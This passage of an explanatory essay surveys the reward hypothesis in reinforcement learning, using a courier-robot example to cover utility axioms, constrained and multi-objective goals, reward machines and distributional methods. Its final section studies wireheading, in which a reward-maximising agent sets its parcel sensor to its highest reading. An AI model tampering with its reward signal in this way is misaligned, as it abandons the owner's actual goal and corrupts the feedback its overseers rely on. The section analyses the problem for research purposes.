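- Expected parcels: 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.2

The lottery meets the limit exactly and averages more parcels than route A, so the owner prefers it to route A.

No expected utility can represent these preferences. The lottery's expected utility would be 0.8 × U(A) + 0.2 × U(B), which is higher than U(A) only if U(B) is higher than U(A). But the owner prefers A to B. The preferences violate independence, because moving a fifth of the probability from A to B, which the owner likes less, produces a lottery the owner likes more. The goal also violates continuity. The owner prefers the lottery to A, and A to B, so some mixture of the lottery and B should be exactly as good as A. But the slightest extra chance of B breaks the limit.

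A bigger state doesn't help here, because an expected sum of rewards is always an expected utility, even if the rewards depend on the whole history. Replacing the limit with a fine for each day with fewer than five parcels doesn't help either, because no fine makes the lottery the only best policy. If the fine is worth 2 parcels, route B's expected reward is 6 − ½ × 2 = 5, the same as route A's. The lottery is then one of the best policies, but so is taking route B every day. A smaller fine makes taking B every day the best policy, and a larger one makes taking A every day the best.

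Unlike the previous goal, maximising the chance of delivering at least five parcels can be written as an average over days, though both goals involve the probability of a bad day. The owner can give the robot a reward of 1 at the end of the day if it has delivered five or more and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, the expected return equals the chance of success, which is 1 for route A, 0.5 for route B and 0.9 for the lottery.

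Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's defence of independence suggests that the owner with the 10% limit is being irrational. They imagine that the coin has already been tossed but nobody has looked at it yet. In the courier example, if the draw came up A, there is nothing to decide. If it came up B, the robot is about to take a route with a 50% chance of failure, which the owner would reject if asked at that moment. It seems odd to adopt a plan that you would want to cancel as soon as it took effect.

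The owner might reply that the limit was always meant for the policy as a whole, not for a particular morning. Perhaps a customer's contract allows one bad day in ten. If the contract counts the bad days that actually occur over a year, the owner can treat the year as one long history and give a reward at the end based on the count. The conflict with independence remains only if the owner cares about the probability itself before the draw. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that goals with constraints don't always fit what they mean by "goals and purposes".

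### Several objectives at once

A constraint is one way of combining two objectives. Skalse and Abate study the general case, in which policies are ranked by combining their expected returns under several reward functions. They prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce such a ranking only if it amounts to maximising a weighted sum of those returns. A single Markov reward therefore cannot express goals such as maximising the lowest return or the number of returns that reach a threshold, except in special cases where the combination makes no real difference.

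Suppose the courier serves an east and a west district. It can deliver 10 parcels a day to the east and none to the west, do the reverse, or toss a coin each morning to choose between the two, which gives each district an average of 5 parcels a day. If the owner wants the worse-served district's average to be as high as possible, each fixed policy scores 0 and the coin toss scores 5. Under any weighted sum of the two districts' averages, the coin toss scores halfway between the fixed policies, so it can't beat both.

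Skalse and Abate compare their result to a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose each member of a group maximises expected utility, the group does too, and the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is. Harsanyi proved that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. An owner who rejects weighted sums therefore has to reject one of these assumptions. Here the owner would reject independence, an axiom of expected utility theory, because they are indifferent between the two fixed policies but prefer a coin toss between them.

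A defender of independence can say that if fairness matters, it should be part of the outcome. For example, the owner could set the robot's reward each day to the smaller of the two districts' totals. The coin toss would then always give a reward of 0, because one district gets no parcels, while delivering 5 parcels to each would give a reward of 5. This is a different goal, and perhaps a better one, but it won't satisfy someone who thinks the districts deserve an equal chance.

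### Absolute priorities

The courier that rules out avoidable scratches and only then compares parcels has a lexicographic goal, so called because it works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. This goal violates continuity. The owner prefers 6 parcels and no scratch to 5 parcels and no scratch, and prefers either to a scratch. But adding even a tiny chance of a scratch to the 6-parcel day makes it worse than the 5-parcel day, so no chance of a scratch would make the two days equally good.

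The defence of continuity is that hardly anyone means such a priority literally. If every trip carries some risk of a scratch, and no number of parcels can make up for that risk, the robot should never leave the garage. An owner who sends it out anyway accepts some rate of exchange between parcels and scratches, even if one scratch counts for a great many parcels.

In practice, a high exchange rate between scratches and parcels may be enough for the owner. Suppose no policy delivers more than 12 parcels, and any two available deterministic policies with different expected scratches differ by at least 0.01 scratches. If one scratch counts as much as more than 12 ÷ 0.01 = 1,200 parcels, the weighted sum ranks those policies exactly as the lexicographic goal does. This fails if the robot can also randomise, because two policies can then differ in expected scratches by an arbitrarily small amount.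 Skalse and Abate count lexicographic goals as inexpressible because their theorem covers randomised policies too. Abel and Ho, citing 2025 work by Shakerinava and others, also list these goals as more expressive than Markov rewards, but add that they don't support the usual step-by-step calculation.

Alexander (2020) uses a similar idea in *The Archimedean trap* to argue that traditional reinforcement learning will probably not produce an artificial general intelligence. Real numbers have the Archimedean property, which means that enough copies of any positive number, however small, add up to more than any given number. If no number of parcels can make up for a scratch, their values don't have this property. Alexander extends the idea to structures that aren't made of numbers and shows that real numbers can't measure non-Archimedean ones accurately. He argues that an artificial general intelligence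 should be able to handle tasks with non-Archimedean rewards, which traditional reinforcement learning can't represent accurately because it uses real numbers. He also suggests two changes to reinforcement learning that would remove this obstacle.

The mathematical claim doesn't fully support his conclusion. An inaccurate measurement can still lead to the right behaviour, as the 1,200-parcel scratch does. A system might also learn to reason about absolute priorities even if its training rewards were ordinary numbers.

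### Caution about risk

Skalse and Abate also consider someone who would take a reliable 5 units of reward over an even chance of 11 or nothing. Economists usually model such caution with a utility that rises more slowly as the reward grows. If the utility of a day is the square root of the number of parcels, the first parcel adds 1 to the utility and the twelfth adds about 0.15. Route A is then worth about 2.24 and route B about 1.73.

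A Markov reward can't do this if the state doesn't include the number of parcels delivered so far. Skalse and Abate prove a general version for discount factors of at least 0.5. If two Markov rewards rank all conceivable histories the same way, the return from one equals the return from the other multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant. One return therefore can't be a curved function of the other, such as its square root or logarithm.

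There is an exception when only some histories are possible. In a tree-shaped environment, where the agent never returns to a state it has left, each state reveals the whole history, so the designer can make the return any function of that history. Skalse and Abate don't think this helps much, because the designer would need to know the environment in detail and the same reward would lead to different behaviour in another environment.

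This kind of caution violates only the fifth axiom, so an expected sum of rewards can express it once the parcel count is added to the state. Abel and Ho mention 2025 work by Ávila Pires and others that also adds a running total to the state, for goals such as keeping the return within a certain range.

Other kinds of caution also violate independence. Suppose an agent maximises its average return minus 4 times the variance, a measure of how widely the returns spread. A guaranteed return of 1 scores 1, and a guaranteed return of 0 scores 0. A coin toss between them has an average of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, so it scores −0.5. Since the agent prefers 1 to 0, independence requires it to prefer the coin toss to a guaranteed 0, but it scores the coin toss lower.

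Bowling and colleagues discuss an agent of this type that first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses 0 or 1 itself. With a large enough penalty on variance, it should choose the opposite of what it received. They attribute the problem to the fifth axiom and suggest adding information to the state. An expected sum of rewards can then express the best behaviour, but not the agent's full ranking of policies, because that ranking violates independence.

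In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues cite the Allais paradox as a reason to doubt independence. In the usual version, people first choose between $1 million for certain and a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many take the certain million. They then choose between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, and many of the same people take the second. Within each choice, both options have an 89% chance of the same outcome, which is $1 million in the first choice and nothing in the second. The options differ only in the remaining 11%, and they differ in the same way in both choices, so independence requires anyone who prefers the certain million to prefer the 11% chance of $1 million too.

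One response is that people make mistakes. Bowling and colleagues say that how people behave is a separate matter from how their goals can be expressed. Another response is that losing a guaranteed million brings a special kind of regret, which should count as part of the outcome. This makes the choices consistent with independence. But if we may redescribe the outcomes whenever someone seems to violate an axiom, the axiom no longer rules anything out, and the reward hypothesis becomes true but almost trivial.

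### What the robot could have done

The owner might also tell the courier robot always to keep enough charge to get back to the depot. This requires the robot to stay able to return, whether or not it does. Skalse and Abate call such goals modal, after the philosophical term for facts about what is possible or necessary.

A designer who knows the town can easily turn this into a reward by listing all the states from which the robot can't return and penalising it for entering them. But being at the harbour with 20% charge may be safe in a town with a charging station nearby and leave the robot stranded in a town without one. Skalse and Abate prove that an ordinary reward can express any modal goal in a given environment, but that no single reward works in all environments unless the goal never really depended on what was possible. They think that having to tailor the reward to each environment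 defeats the purpose of reinforcement learning, which is supposed to work in environments that nobody has mapped in advance.

Modal goals can satisfy all of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms within any one town. They conflict instead with Bowling and colleagues' prior assumption that goals are about histories and make no reference to the environment. A defender of the assumption could say that a rational owner cares only about what happens when the robot needs to return, not about the ability itself. Alternatively, the engineer could give the robot a gauge that shows whether the depot is still in range. The history would then include the ability to return, and an ordinary reward could depend on it, but someone would still have to build a gauge that works in every town.

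### When neither option is better

Under every goal discussed so far, any two policies can be compared, even if they turn out to be equally good. In *Three Dogmas*, Abel and colleagues question whether this has to be true of every goal. They draw on the philosopher Ruth Chang's work on values that may be incomparable, such as happiness and justice. It is also not obvious how to measure a walk on the beach and a breakfast on the same scale. Abel and colleagues don't reject the reward hypothesis, but they warn that anyone who writes down a Markov reward assumes that the goal satisfies all five axioms, including completeness.

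Incomparability is different from indifference. If the owner is indifferent between a quiet route and a fast one, one extra parcel on the quiet route should make the owner prefer it, but if the two routes are incomparable, the owner may still have no preference.

The simplest argument for completeness is that an agent has to do something, which was Welch's point about the robot arm with two reward signals. But an agent can pick an option without thinking it is at least as good as the others. A stronger argument is that an agent with incomparable options can end up worse off by its own standards. The owner might swap the quiet route with the extra parcel for the fast route, and later swap the fast route for the quiet one without the extra parcel, because neither option is better in either swap. The owner has then lost a parcel and gained nothing. An owner who remembers the first swap can refuse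 the second, so the argument shows that incomplete preferences need some care but doesn't show that they are irrational.

Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, argue for allowing incomparability in systems that learn what people want by asking an expert to compare pairs of histories. When the expert can't choose, developers often discard the comparison. Drago and colleagues instead let the expert answer that the two histories are incomparable, and treat this as information about where objectives such as speed and safety conflict. They rely on the mathematician Robert Aumann, who argued in 1962 that forcing a choice in such cases violates the expert's rationality, and they note that von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves had doubts about completeness.

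Without completeness, numbers can still represent the expert's preferences, but each history needs several, one for each objective. The expert prefers one history to another only if it does better on at least one objective and no worse on the others. Drago and colleagues show that with two or more objectives, no model that meets their basic requirements has a convex loss (an error measure shaped like a single bowl). A learner that keeps reducing its error may therefore get stuck at a local optimum. There is also usually no single best policy, only a set of Pareto-optimal ones, and the expert's preferences don't determine which the robot should follow.

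## How can a machine learn goals that one fixed reward does not capture?

The courier robot's owner may want things that no single reward over the robot's location and remaining load can express. Engineers can give the learner more information, such as the current goal or a short record of what has happened, so that an ordinary reward works again. Alternatively, they can change what the learner maximises. Bellman's equation, which lets the learner calculate values step by step, usually still holds with the extra information but often fails under a new objective.

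### Giving the policy a goal as input

Suppose the owner sends the robot to the harbour today and to the market tomorrow. A policy trained only on a reward for reaching the harbour will not have learned to reach the market. In goal-conditioned learning, the policy and the action values both take the goal as an input alongside the state. Q(s, a, g) is the expected return from taking action a in state s when the goal is g.

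*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski et al., 2017) uses a simple reward of −1 at every step until the agent reaches its goal. For any one goal, this is an ordinary Markov reward, and Bellman's equation still holds once the goal is part of the state. The goal here is an objective, but it is also a representation in a modest sense, because the policy takes it as an input that guides its actions.

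An untrained agent almost never reaches a distant goal, so it receives −1 at every step whatever it does and has nothing to learn from. Andrychowicz and colleagues compare this to a hockey player whose shot misses the net on the right. The player has not learned how to hit this net, but the same shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right.

Hindsight relabelling applies this idea to stored experience. After each attempt, the agent saves every step with the goal it was pursuing, then saves a second copy with a different goal, such as the state it ended up in. It recalculates the rewards for the second copy, which then records a success. The agent trains on both copies, so it needs a method that can learn from actions taken toward a different goal. Q-learning can do this because its update uses the best next action, whether or not the agent took it.

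Andrychowicz and colleagues illustrated the method with a puzzle. The state is a row of bits, each action flips one bit, and the goal is a randomly chosen target row. Suppose the agent starts at 000 with the target 111, flips the first two bits and stops at 110. It has failed, but the same two flips would have solved the puzzle if the target had been 110. With 40 bits there are about 1.1 trillion possible rows, so an agent that flips bits at random will almost never reach its target. A deep Q-network (DQN), which is Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table, solved the puzzle for up to 13 bits without relabelling and up to 50 with it.

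In another comparison, *Hindsight policy gradients* (2017), a plain DQN could not learn the puzzle even with 8 bits, while a DQN with relabelling could. So the number of bits at which the plain method fails depends on the set-up, but relabelling helped in both comparisons.

The puzzle suits relabelling well, since any row can serve as a goal and nothing happens by chance. Andrychowicz and colleagues acknowledge that a reward based on the number of wrong bits would also have worked, but they argue that such rewards are hard to design for more complicated tasks. They also trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck and pick up a box. With relabelling, the arm learned better from a plain success-or-failure reward than from one that gave credit for progress. The trained policies also worked on a physical robot.

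The amount of relabelling can affect how well an agent learns. *Adaptable Hindsight Experience Replay for Search-Based Learning* (2025) combines the method with AlphaZero, a program that learns by searching through possible moves, and tests it on tasks including the 50-bit puzzle. The agent struggled to learn when it had too few relabelled samples, but it forgot earlier experience and became less stable when it had too many.

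Chance can also make relabelled experience misleading. Suppose the courier takes route B 100 times and finds the bridge open on 50 of those trips. If it relabels each trip with the place where it ended up, it attaches the goal "across town" only to the 50 trips when the bridge was open. Route B then appears to get across town every time. Trips that had this goal from the start pull the estimated chance of success back towards one half, but only part of the way.

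Goal-conditioned learning also restricts what a goal can be. With relabelling, the agent must be able to identify which goal a state satisfies from the state alone. This is possible for "Be at the harbour", but for "Deliver the parcels in the order you collected them" it is possible only if the state includes a record of the order.

### Learning to reach goals without a designed reward

Contrastive reinforcement learning removes the need to design a reward for reaching goals. The learner stores its past runs and trains a network, the critic, to recognise which later states belong to which run. The critic sees a state and an action, together with one state that came later in the same run and several from other runs. It gives each candidate a score, and training raises the score of the true one relative to the rest:

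share of the true candidate = e^(its score) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all candidates

If the true candidate scores 2 and two others each score 0, its share is about 0.79, and training pushes this towards 1. Roughly, a state gets a high score if it follows this action more often than it occurs in general. A second network, the policy, learns to choose the action with the highest score for whatever goal it is given.

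Although nobody writes a reward, the method fits the standard definition of reinforcement learning. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) defines the reward as the probability of being at the goal on the next step, multiplied by 1 − γ. The expected discounted return is then the discounted probability of being at the goal in the future, which the critic is meant to capture. Contrastive learning therefore changes how the learner estimates values, replacing the one-step corrections of Q-learning with a classification task, but it doesn't widen the class of objectives. Someone still has to choose the goals and decide which features of a state count towards them.

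Wang and colleagues tried much deeper networks, with up to 1,024 layers instead of the 2 to 5 or so usually used in reinforcement learning. They tested the method on ten simulated tasks with robot arms, four-legged "ants" and humanoids, and counted how many of 1,000 time steps the agent spent near its goal. In the basic humanoid task, the count rose from about 13 with 4 layers to 649 with 64 layers. In the largest humanoid maze, it rose about a thousandfold, from 0.06 to 59, but the agent still spent less than 6% of the time near its goal.

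Performance often jumped at a particular network depth instead of rising smoothly. With 4 layers the humanoid fell or threw itself towards the target, and with 16 it walked there upright. In a maze, with 256 layers, it learned to vault over a wall in its way. Depth also helped the ant to combine what it had learned. Wang and colleagues trained it only on goals up to 3 units from the start, then tested it on goals up to about 6 units away, around a wall. With 4 layers the ant reached only the nearest test goals, while with 64 it sometimes reached the furthest.

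Better exploration, and the better data it produces, can explain only part of the advantage of deeper networks. Wang and colleagues tested this by training a deep and a shallow network on the same experience, which a third network had collected. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the collector was deep, but both did badly when it was shallow.

The deep version beat five other goal-reaching methods on eight of the ten tasks. The exceptions were two humanoid mazes, where soft actor-critic, a standard method that learns from rewards, improved faster at first and ended with about the same performance. Training on the basic humanoid task also took 11 hours with 64 layers, compared with half an hour for soft actor-critic. The gains from depth mostly disappeared when training used only a fixed set of recorded runs. In two of three such tests, going from 4 to 64 layers made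 performance much worse.

### Goals with an order

The goal "fetch the key, then open the door, and never enter the red room" describes a sequence of events, so no single state shows whether a robot has achieved it. Temporal logic is a formal language for such goals. It adds operators such as "eventually" and "always" to the usual "and", "or" and "not". The goal above becomes "eventually (key and eventually door) and always not red".

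A computer can turn a formula like this into a small automaton, a device that is always in one of a few states and changes state when certain events happen. If the automaton also pays out rewards, researchers call it a reward machine. Abel and Ho cite work by Icarte and others from 2022 on this approach. For the key and the door, four states are enough:

- **No key:** picking up the key leads to "has key", and entering the red room leads to "failed".
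- **Has key:** reaching the door leads to "done" and pays a reward of 1, and entering the red room leads to "failed".
- **Done** and **failed:** the task is over.

The reward now depends only on the robot's position, its action and the state of the machine, so it is Markov again. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the robot is one step from the door and three steps from the key. If the robot has the key, its next step earns the reward, so the value of its situation is 1. Without the key, the robot needs three steps to fetch it and four more to reach the door, so the reward comes on the seventh step and the value is 0.9⁶, or about 0.53. A table with a single value for this position would be wrong in at least one case.

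Ordinary Q-learning works on the combined state. In a building with 50 positions, the learner needs values for only 100 combinations, because the task is over in two of the machine's four states. The learner can also use each real step more than once, because the engineer has written down the machine's rules. A move along a corridor changes the robot's position in the same way with or without the key, so one move can update the values for both cases. This resembles hindsight relabelling, except that the learner changes the recorded progress instead of the goal.

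The approach needs a detector for the key, the door and the red room, and a mistake by the detector becomes a mistake in the reward. The machine's memory is also finite. Abel and Ho describe what temporal logic can express in terms of regular expressions, which are patterns that a device with a fixed amount of memory can check. "Make exactly as many deliveries to the east as to the west" is not such a pattern if the number of deliveries has no limit, because the machine would have to count without limit.

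The robot may also risk breaking a rule that says "never". Suppose a shortcut takes five steps but has a 10% chance of putting the robot in the red room, while the safe route takes nine steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, the shortcut is worth 0.9 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.59 and the safe route 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43, so the robot takes the shortcut. Without discounting, the values are 0.9 and 1, so it takes the safe route. The automaton records the prohibition correctly in both cases, but how strictly the robot obeys it depends on the rewards and the discount factor.

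### Goals about the pattern of visits

Suppose an agent enters one of two rooms, and its owner wants it to choose each room half the time. Let p be the probability that it enters the first room, and let r₁ and r₂ be the rewards for the two rooms. Then

expected reward = p × r₁ + (1 − p) × r₂ = r₂ + p × (r₁ − r₂)

This is a straight line in p. If r₁ is larger, the best choice is p = 1, and if r₂ is larger, it is p = 0. If they are equal, every p is equally good. So p = ½ can tie for best, but no fixed reward makes it the only best choice.

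Convex reinforcement learning handles such goals by scoring how often the agent visits each state and takes each action there. Ordinary expected return is a special case in which the score is a weighted sum of these frequencies, with the rewards as weights. The owner of the two rooms could instead use −(p − ½)², which is highest when p is exactly one half. The name comes from the penalty (p − ½)², which is convex, meaning its graph is shaped like a bowl.

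One way to learn such a goal is to solve a series of ordinary problems, each with a different reward. In each round, the agent works out how much extra visits to each place would raise or lower its current score, and uses that amount as a temporary reward. Suppose the agent starts with p = 1. The slope of −(p − ½)² there is −1, so visits to the first room get a reward of −1 and visits to the second get 0. The best policy for this reward always enters the second room. If the agent mixes the old and new policies equally, it reaches p = ½. The slope there is 0, so no further change helps and learning stops. Larger problems take many rounds, with a smaller share of the new policy mixed in each time.

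Each round is ordinary reinforcement learning with a Markov reward, so Bellman's equation still works within a round. The equation doesn't work for the goal as a whole, because the benefit of another visit to the first room depends on how often the agent already goes there, which a fixed table of action values can't represent.

The convex score depends only on averages, so an agent that picks a room by coin toss before each visit scores the same as one that alternates between the rooms. An owner who prefers alternation can add the previous choice to the state and reward the agent for switching, as with the depots.

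### Limits and whole distributions of returns

In a constrained problem, the learner maximises one expected return while keeping another quantity within a limit, such as the owner's 10% limit on the chance of a bad day. Under that limit, the courier's best plan was to take route B with probability 0.2 and route A otherwise. No fixed fine could make this plan better than every other.

A learner can avoid this problem by adjusting the fine after each round of training. It raises the fine if the chance of a bad day is above the limit and lowers it if the chance is below. Suppose it changes the fine by the difference between the chance and the limit. Route B has a 50% chance of a bad day, so a round with route B raises the fine by 0.4. A round with route A lowers it by 0.1.

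The robot takes route B whenever the fine is below 2 parcels. If the fine starts at 1.95, the robot takes route B and the fine rises to 2.35. The robot then takes route A for four rounds, until the fine is back at 1.95, and the cycle repeats. It takes route B in one round out of five, as in the best plan. The designer has to keep this average over the rounds, because the policy from the last round alone is always either A or B. The robot also breaks the limit in some rounds, which could be a problem if it is learning on real customers.

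Other goals concern the whole distribution of returns. In *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) give the example of an agent that should collect exactly three apples. They add a running total, called the stock, to the state. If each apple gives a reward of 1 and there is no discounting, the agent can start with a stock of −3 and try to finish as close to 0 as possible. Starting the same agent at −2 makes it collect two apples. Like a goal-conditioned policy, it can therefore pursue many targets without further training.

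With discounting, the stock changes after each reward r according to

new stock = (old stock + r) ÷ γ

Dividing by γ keeps past rewards on the same scale as the discounted rewards still to come.

The learner then estimates the full distribution of future returns for each state, stock and action, because the average alone can lead it to choose the wrong action. Suppose the stock is −3. One action brings exactly 2 more apples, and another brings either 0 or 6 with equal probability. The second averages 3, which would meet the target exactly, but it always misses by 3. The first is the better choice because it always misses by only 1.

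Ávila Pires and colleagues built an agent of this kind and tested it on a small grid where some squares gave positive rewards and others negative. They asked it for eight different returns between −8 and 7, and it missed by no more than 0.15 on average. They then trained it on the video game Pong, with episodes cut to 25 seconds, and asked for particular discounted scores instead of the highest possible one. For a target of 2 it averaged 1.90, and for −4 it averaged −3.97. For a target of 4 it reached only 2.26, which they attribute to a lack of suitable training data. The Pong results depended on replacing the stock in recorded games with other values, much as hindsight relabelling replaces the goal.

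The same method can make an agent cautious. Conditional value-at-risk is the average return over the worst share of cases, such as the worst half. Over the worst half of days, route A averages 5 and route B averages 0. Route B is better only if the owner averages over more than about the worst 86% of days. Ávila Pires and colleagues trained a single agent in a grid with a safe exit and a risky but more rewarding one. The agent mostly chose the safe exit when they set this share low, and chose the risky exit more often as they raised it. Some runs earned nothing. Errors in the estimates could make every action look equally good, and the agent then moved at random.

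Many of these goals could also use an ordinary reward once the stock is in the state. Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that Bowling and colleagues' method of rewarding changes in utility still works if the goal is an expected utility and satisfies some technical conditions. For the three apples, the reward is +1 for each of the first three and −1 for each one after that. In such cases, the main benefits of Ávila Pires and colleagues' own method are that nobody has to work out the reward and that one agent can serve many targets. In tasks of limited length without discounting, their method can also handle a few goals beyond expected utility, such as making sure that the return is never negative, with every violation counting as equally bad.

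Step-by-step calculation still has limits. Suppose the owner wants a return of 0 on half of days and 1 on the other half. Always getting 0 and always getting 1 are equally far from this target, but a coin toss between them meets it exactly. This is the two-room problem with returns in place of rooms. Ávila Pires and colleagues show that their method is unreliable for such goals because it assumes that mixing equally good options makes no difference. They leave open how to extend it to problems with strict constraints.

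### A reasoner with explicit goals

The last method starts from goals as representations. Hammer (2022), in *Reasoning-Learning Systems Based on Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System Theory*, compares Q-learning with OpenNARS for Applications (ONA), a program he developed from the ideas behind NARS. ONA learns statements of the form "if A happens and I do X, then B follows". For each one it keeps two numbers, the share of cases in which the prediction came true and a confidence that grows with the number of cases. It combines them into an expectation:

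expectation = confidence × (share − ½) + ½, where confidence = cases ÷ (cases + 1)

A statement that was right once out of once has an expectation of 0.75. One that was right nine times out of ten has an expectation of about 0.86, so a single lucky success doesn't beat a good record. (In practice, ONA also gives less weight to events that are further apart in time.)

When ONA receives a goal, it looks for statements that end in that goal. If one statement's conditions hold now and its expectation is high enough, ONA carries out its action. Otherwise, ONA turns the conditions into subgoals and searches again, working backwards from the goal to the present situation. To reach the harbour, it might first set the subgoal of being at the bridge. It also tries random actions, especially early on, when it has no useful statements.

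ONA stores what it learns about the world without reference to its current goal. If the destination changes from the harbour to the market, "going north from the bridge leads to the harbour" is still true and may still be useful. A Q-learning table trained to reach the harbour contains only values for that goal, so the robot would have to learn new ones.

Hammer tested both programs on simple versions of *Space Invaders* and Pong and on a robot that collects food in a grid. Each program had ten runs per task and received the same observations. When an action achieved the goal, ONA received an event marking this and the Q-learner received a reward of 1. The final scores were:

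| Task | Measure | ONA | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Space Invaders* | share of shots that hit | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Pong with a stop action | share of balls returned | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Pong without a stop action | share of balls returned | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Grid robot | food collected | 91 | 87 |

The only large difference was in Pong with a stop action, where the bat keeps moving until the program stops it. The observations show only where the ball is relative to the bat, so what happens next also depends on earlier actions, and the Markov assumption fails. The Q-learner never learned to stop the bat, while ONA did in seven of its ten runs. When Hammer removed the stop action, the two programs did equally well. Hammer writes that Q-learning finished slightly ahead in the grid task, but ONA is ahead in his final scores.

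This is limited evidence for explicit goals. Adding the bat's direction to the observations might have fixed the Q-learner's problem in Pong. The Q-learner's discount factor was also only 0.1, so a reward on the third step counted for 1% of an immediate one. Most importantly, the goal never changed during any test. Hammer argues that ONA could switch goals at once but leaves the demonstration to later work. Some reinforcement learners could share this advantage. A model-based learner also keeps its knowledge of the environment separate from its reward, and a goal-conditioned policy can switch between the kinds of goals it trained on.

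The following table compares the methods by the form of the goal and by whether values can still be computed one step at a time.

| Form of the goal | How the machine learns | Does step-by-step value computation survive? |
|---|---|---|
| A state to reach | Q-learning with the goal as an input, plus hindsight relabelling | Yes, with the goal added to the state |
| A state to reach, with no designed reward | Contrastive learning from past runs | The values still exist, but the learner estimates them by classification |
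| Events in a required order | Q-learning with a reward machine | Yes, with the machine's state added |
| A pattern of visits | A series of temporary rewards and a mixture of policies | Only within each round |
| A return subject to a limit | Ordinary learning with an adjustable fine | Only while the fine stays fixed |
| A distribution of returns | Estimates of the whole distribution, with the stock added to the state | Yes for many goals, but not for all |
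| An explicit statement that can change | Learned "if–then" statements and backward planning | No, the reasoner works back from the goal instead |

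## Would an agent built to maximise reward tamper with its reward?

Suppose the courier robot's reward comes from a sensor that counts delivered parcels, and the robot discovers that it can set this sensor to its highest reading. If it does, it gains reward by changing the signal instead of achieving what the signal was meant to measure, which researchers call wireheading. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013) traces the name to a 1954 experiment in which a rat could press a bar to send current through a wire into its brain's reward centre.

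If the robot's training left it with a habit of delivering parcels, it might never touch the sensor. The arguments about wireheading mostly concern idealised agents, which predict the results of each possible action and, by design, choose the one that scores best on some objective. How trained systems behave is a separate, empirical question.

### Observed reward and present utility

The best-known idealised reward maximiser is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI doesn't know which environment it is in, so it considers every environment that a computer program could simulate, including every computable rule for giving rewards. Each environment starts with a weight of 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. An environment whose program is 10 bits shorter than another's therefore starts with 1,024 times the weight. AIXI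 then shifts weight towards the environments that predicted what it observes.

AIXI then looks for the policy with the highest score. In a simplified version of the formula in *Quantum AIXI* (2025), the score is

score = sum over environments of (current weight) × E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ]

AIXI needs no separate rule for exploration. As *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains, an action that reduces uncertainty scores well if the information leads to more reward later. No computer can calculate AIXI's scores exactly, so nobody can build it, but it shows what maximising expected reward would mean without practical limits.

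Every r in AIXI's formula is a reward that the agent expects to observe. An agent could instead score possible futures with a utility function that it holds now. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, compare these two kinds of agent when each takes a single action. Let P(s | a) be the probability that action a leads to state s, and P(r | s) the probability of observing reward r in that state. An action's value is then

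- for the reward agent: the sum over s and r of P(s | a) × P(r | s) × r
- for the utility agent: the sum over s of P(s | a) × u(s)

The observed reward doesn't appear in the utility agent's formula at all. Suppose the utility of a day is the number of parcels delivered, and the sensor's highest reading is 100:

| Action | Average parcels delivered | Value for the reward agent | Value for the utility agent |
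|---|---|---|---|
| Take route A | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Take route B | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Set the sensor to 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

The two agents make the same choice between routes A and B, so an owner who had seen only that choice couldn't tell them apart. When the sensor comes within reach, the reward agent sets it to 100. It would try even if the attempt took all day and worked only one time in ten, because the expected reward of 0.1 × 100 = 10 is still more than 6. The utility agent takes route B because it correctly predicts that changing the sensor delivers no parcels, so it needs no rule against cheating.

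Everitt and Hutter compare this to a thought experiment by the philosopher Robert Nozick, who asked whether you would enter a machine that gave you the most pleasant delusions but left you useless to the real world. A reward agent would enter the machine, unlike a utility agent.

An agent built to maximise reward tampers only if it can reach the sensor, can predict the result and has something to gain. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) point out in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that it has nothing to gain if every state already earns the maximum reward. When all three conditions hold, tampering follows from the agent's objective and isn't a failure to pursue it. *AIXIjs* (2017), which presents a software demonstration of such agents, describes wireheading, or tampering with one's own reward signal, as almost by definition the most rational choice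 for a reward-maximising agent.

### Goertzel's pleasure button

In his 2009 blog post, Goertzel imagined a button that would give whoever pressed it extreme pleasure but do terrible harm to the rest of humanity. According to Welch, Goertzel's daughter said at once that she wouldn't press it, while two men said they would.

Three answers are too few to show much about people in general, but the daughter's refusal illustrates Goertzel's distinction between judging a future by the standards you will have then and judging it by the standards you have now. Anyone who pressed the button would presumably be delighted with the result, so a reward-seeker in Goertzel's sense presses it. The daughter judged the same future by what she cared about when she was asked, and found it terrible.

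Similarly, once the courier robot has set its sensor to 100, the sensor shows a high score whatever happens to the parcels. A reward agent counts those future readings as reward, while a utility agent judges the future by its current utility function.

Tyler accepted that reward-seekers in Goertzel's sense would wirehead, but because he defined reinforcement learning more broadly, he didn't think every reinforcement learner would. A machine whose rewards had always come with gold might decide that its goal was gold, and it would then see wireheading as a very bad way to get gold. Tyler considered people reinforcement learners and pointed out that some of them avoid addictive drugs.

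He also suggested building the goal in by making the machine completely certain that its purpose is to collect gold. If a machine updates its beliefs by the rules of probability, no evidence can change a belief it holds with probability 1.

However, AIXI could be certain that its designers wanted gold and still take over its reward signal, because it maximises expected reward whatever it believes about its purpose. Tyler's suggestion works only if the belief determines what the machine maximises, in which case the machine is already a utility agent. But his objection to Goertzel's definition is sound, because a system can learn from rewards without planning to maximise them.

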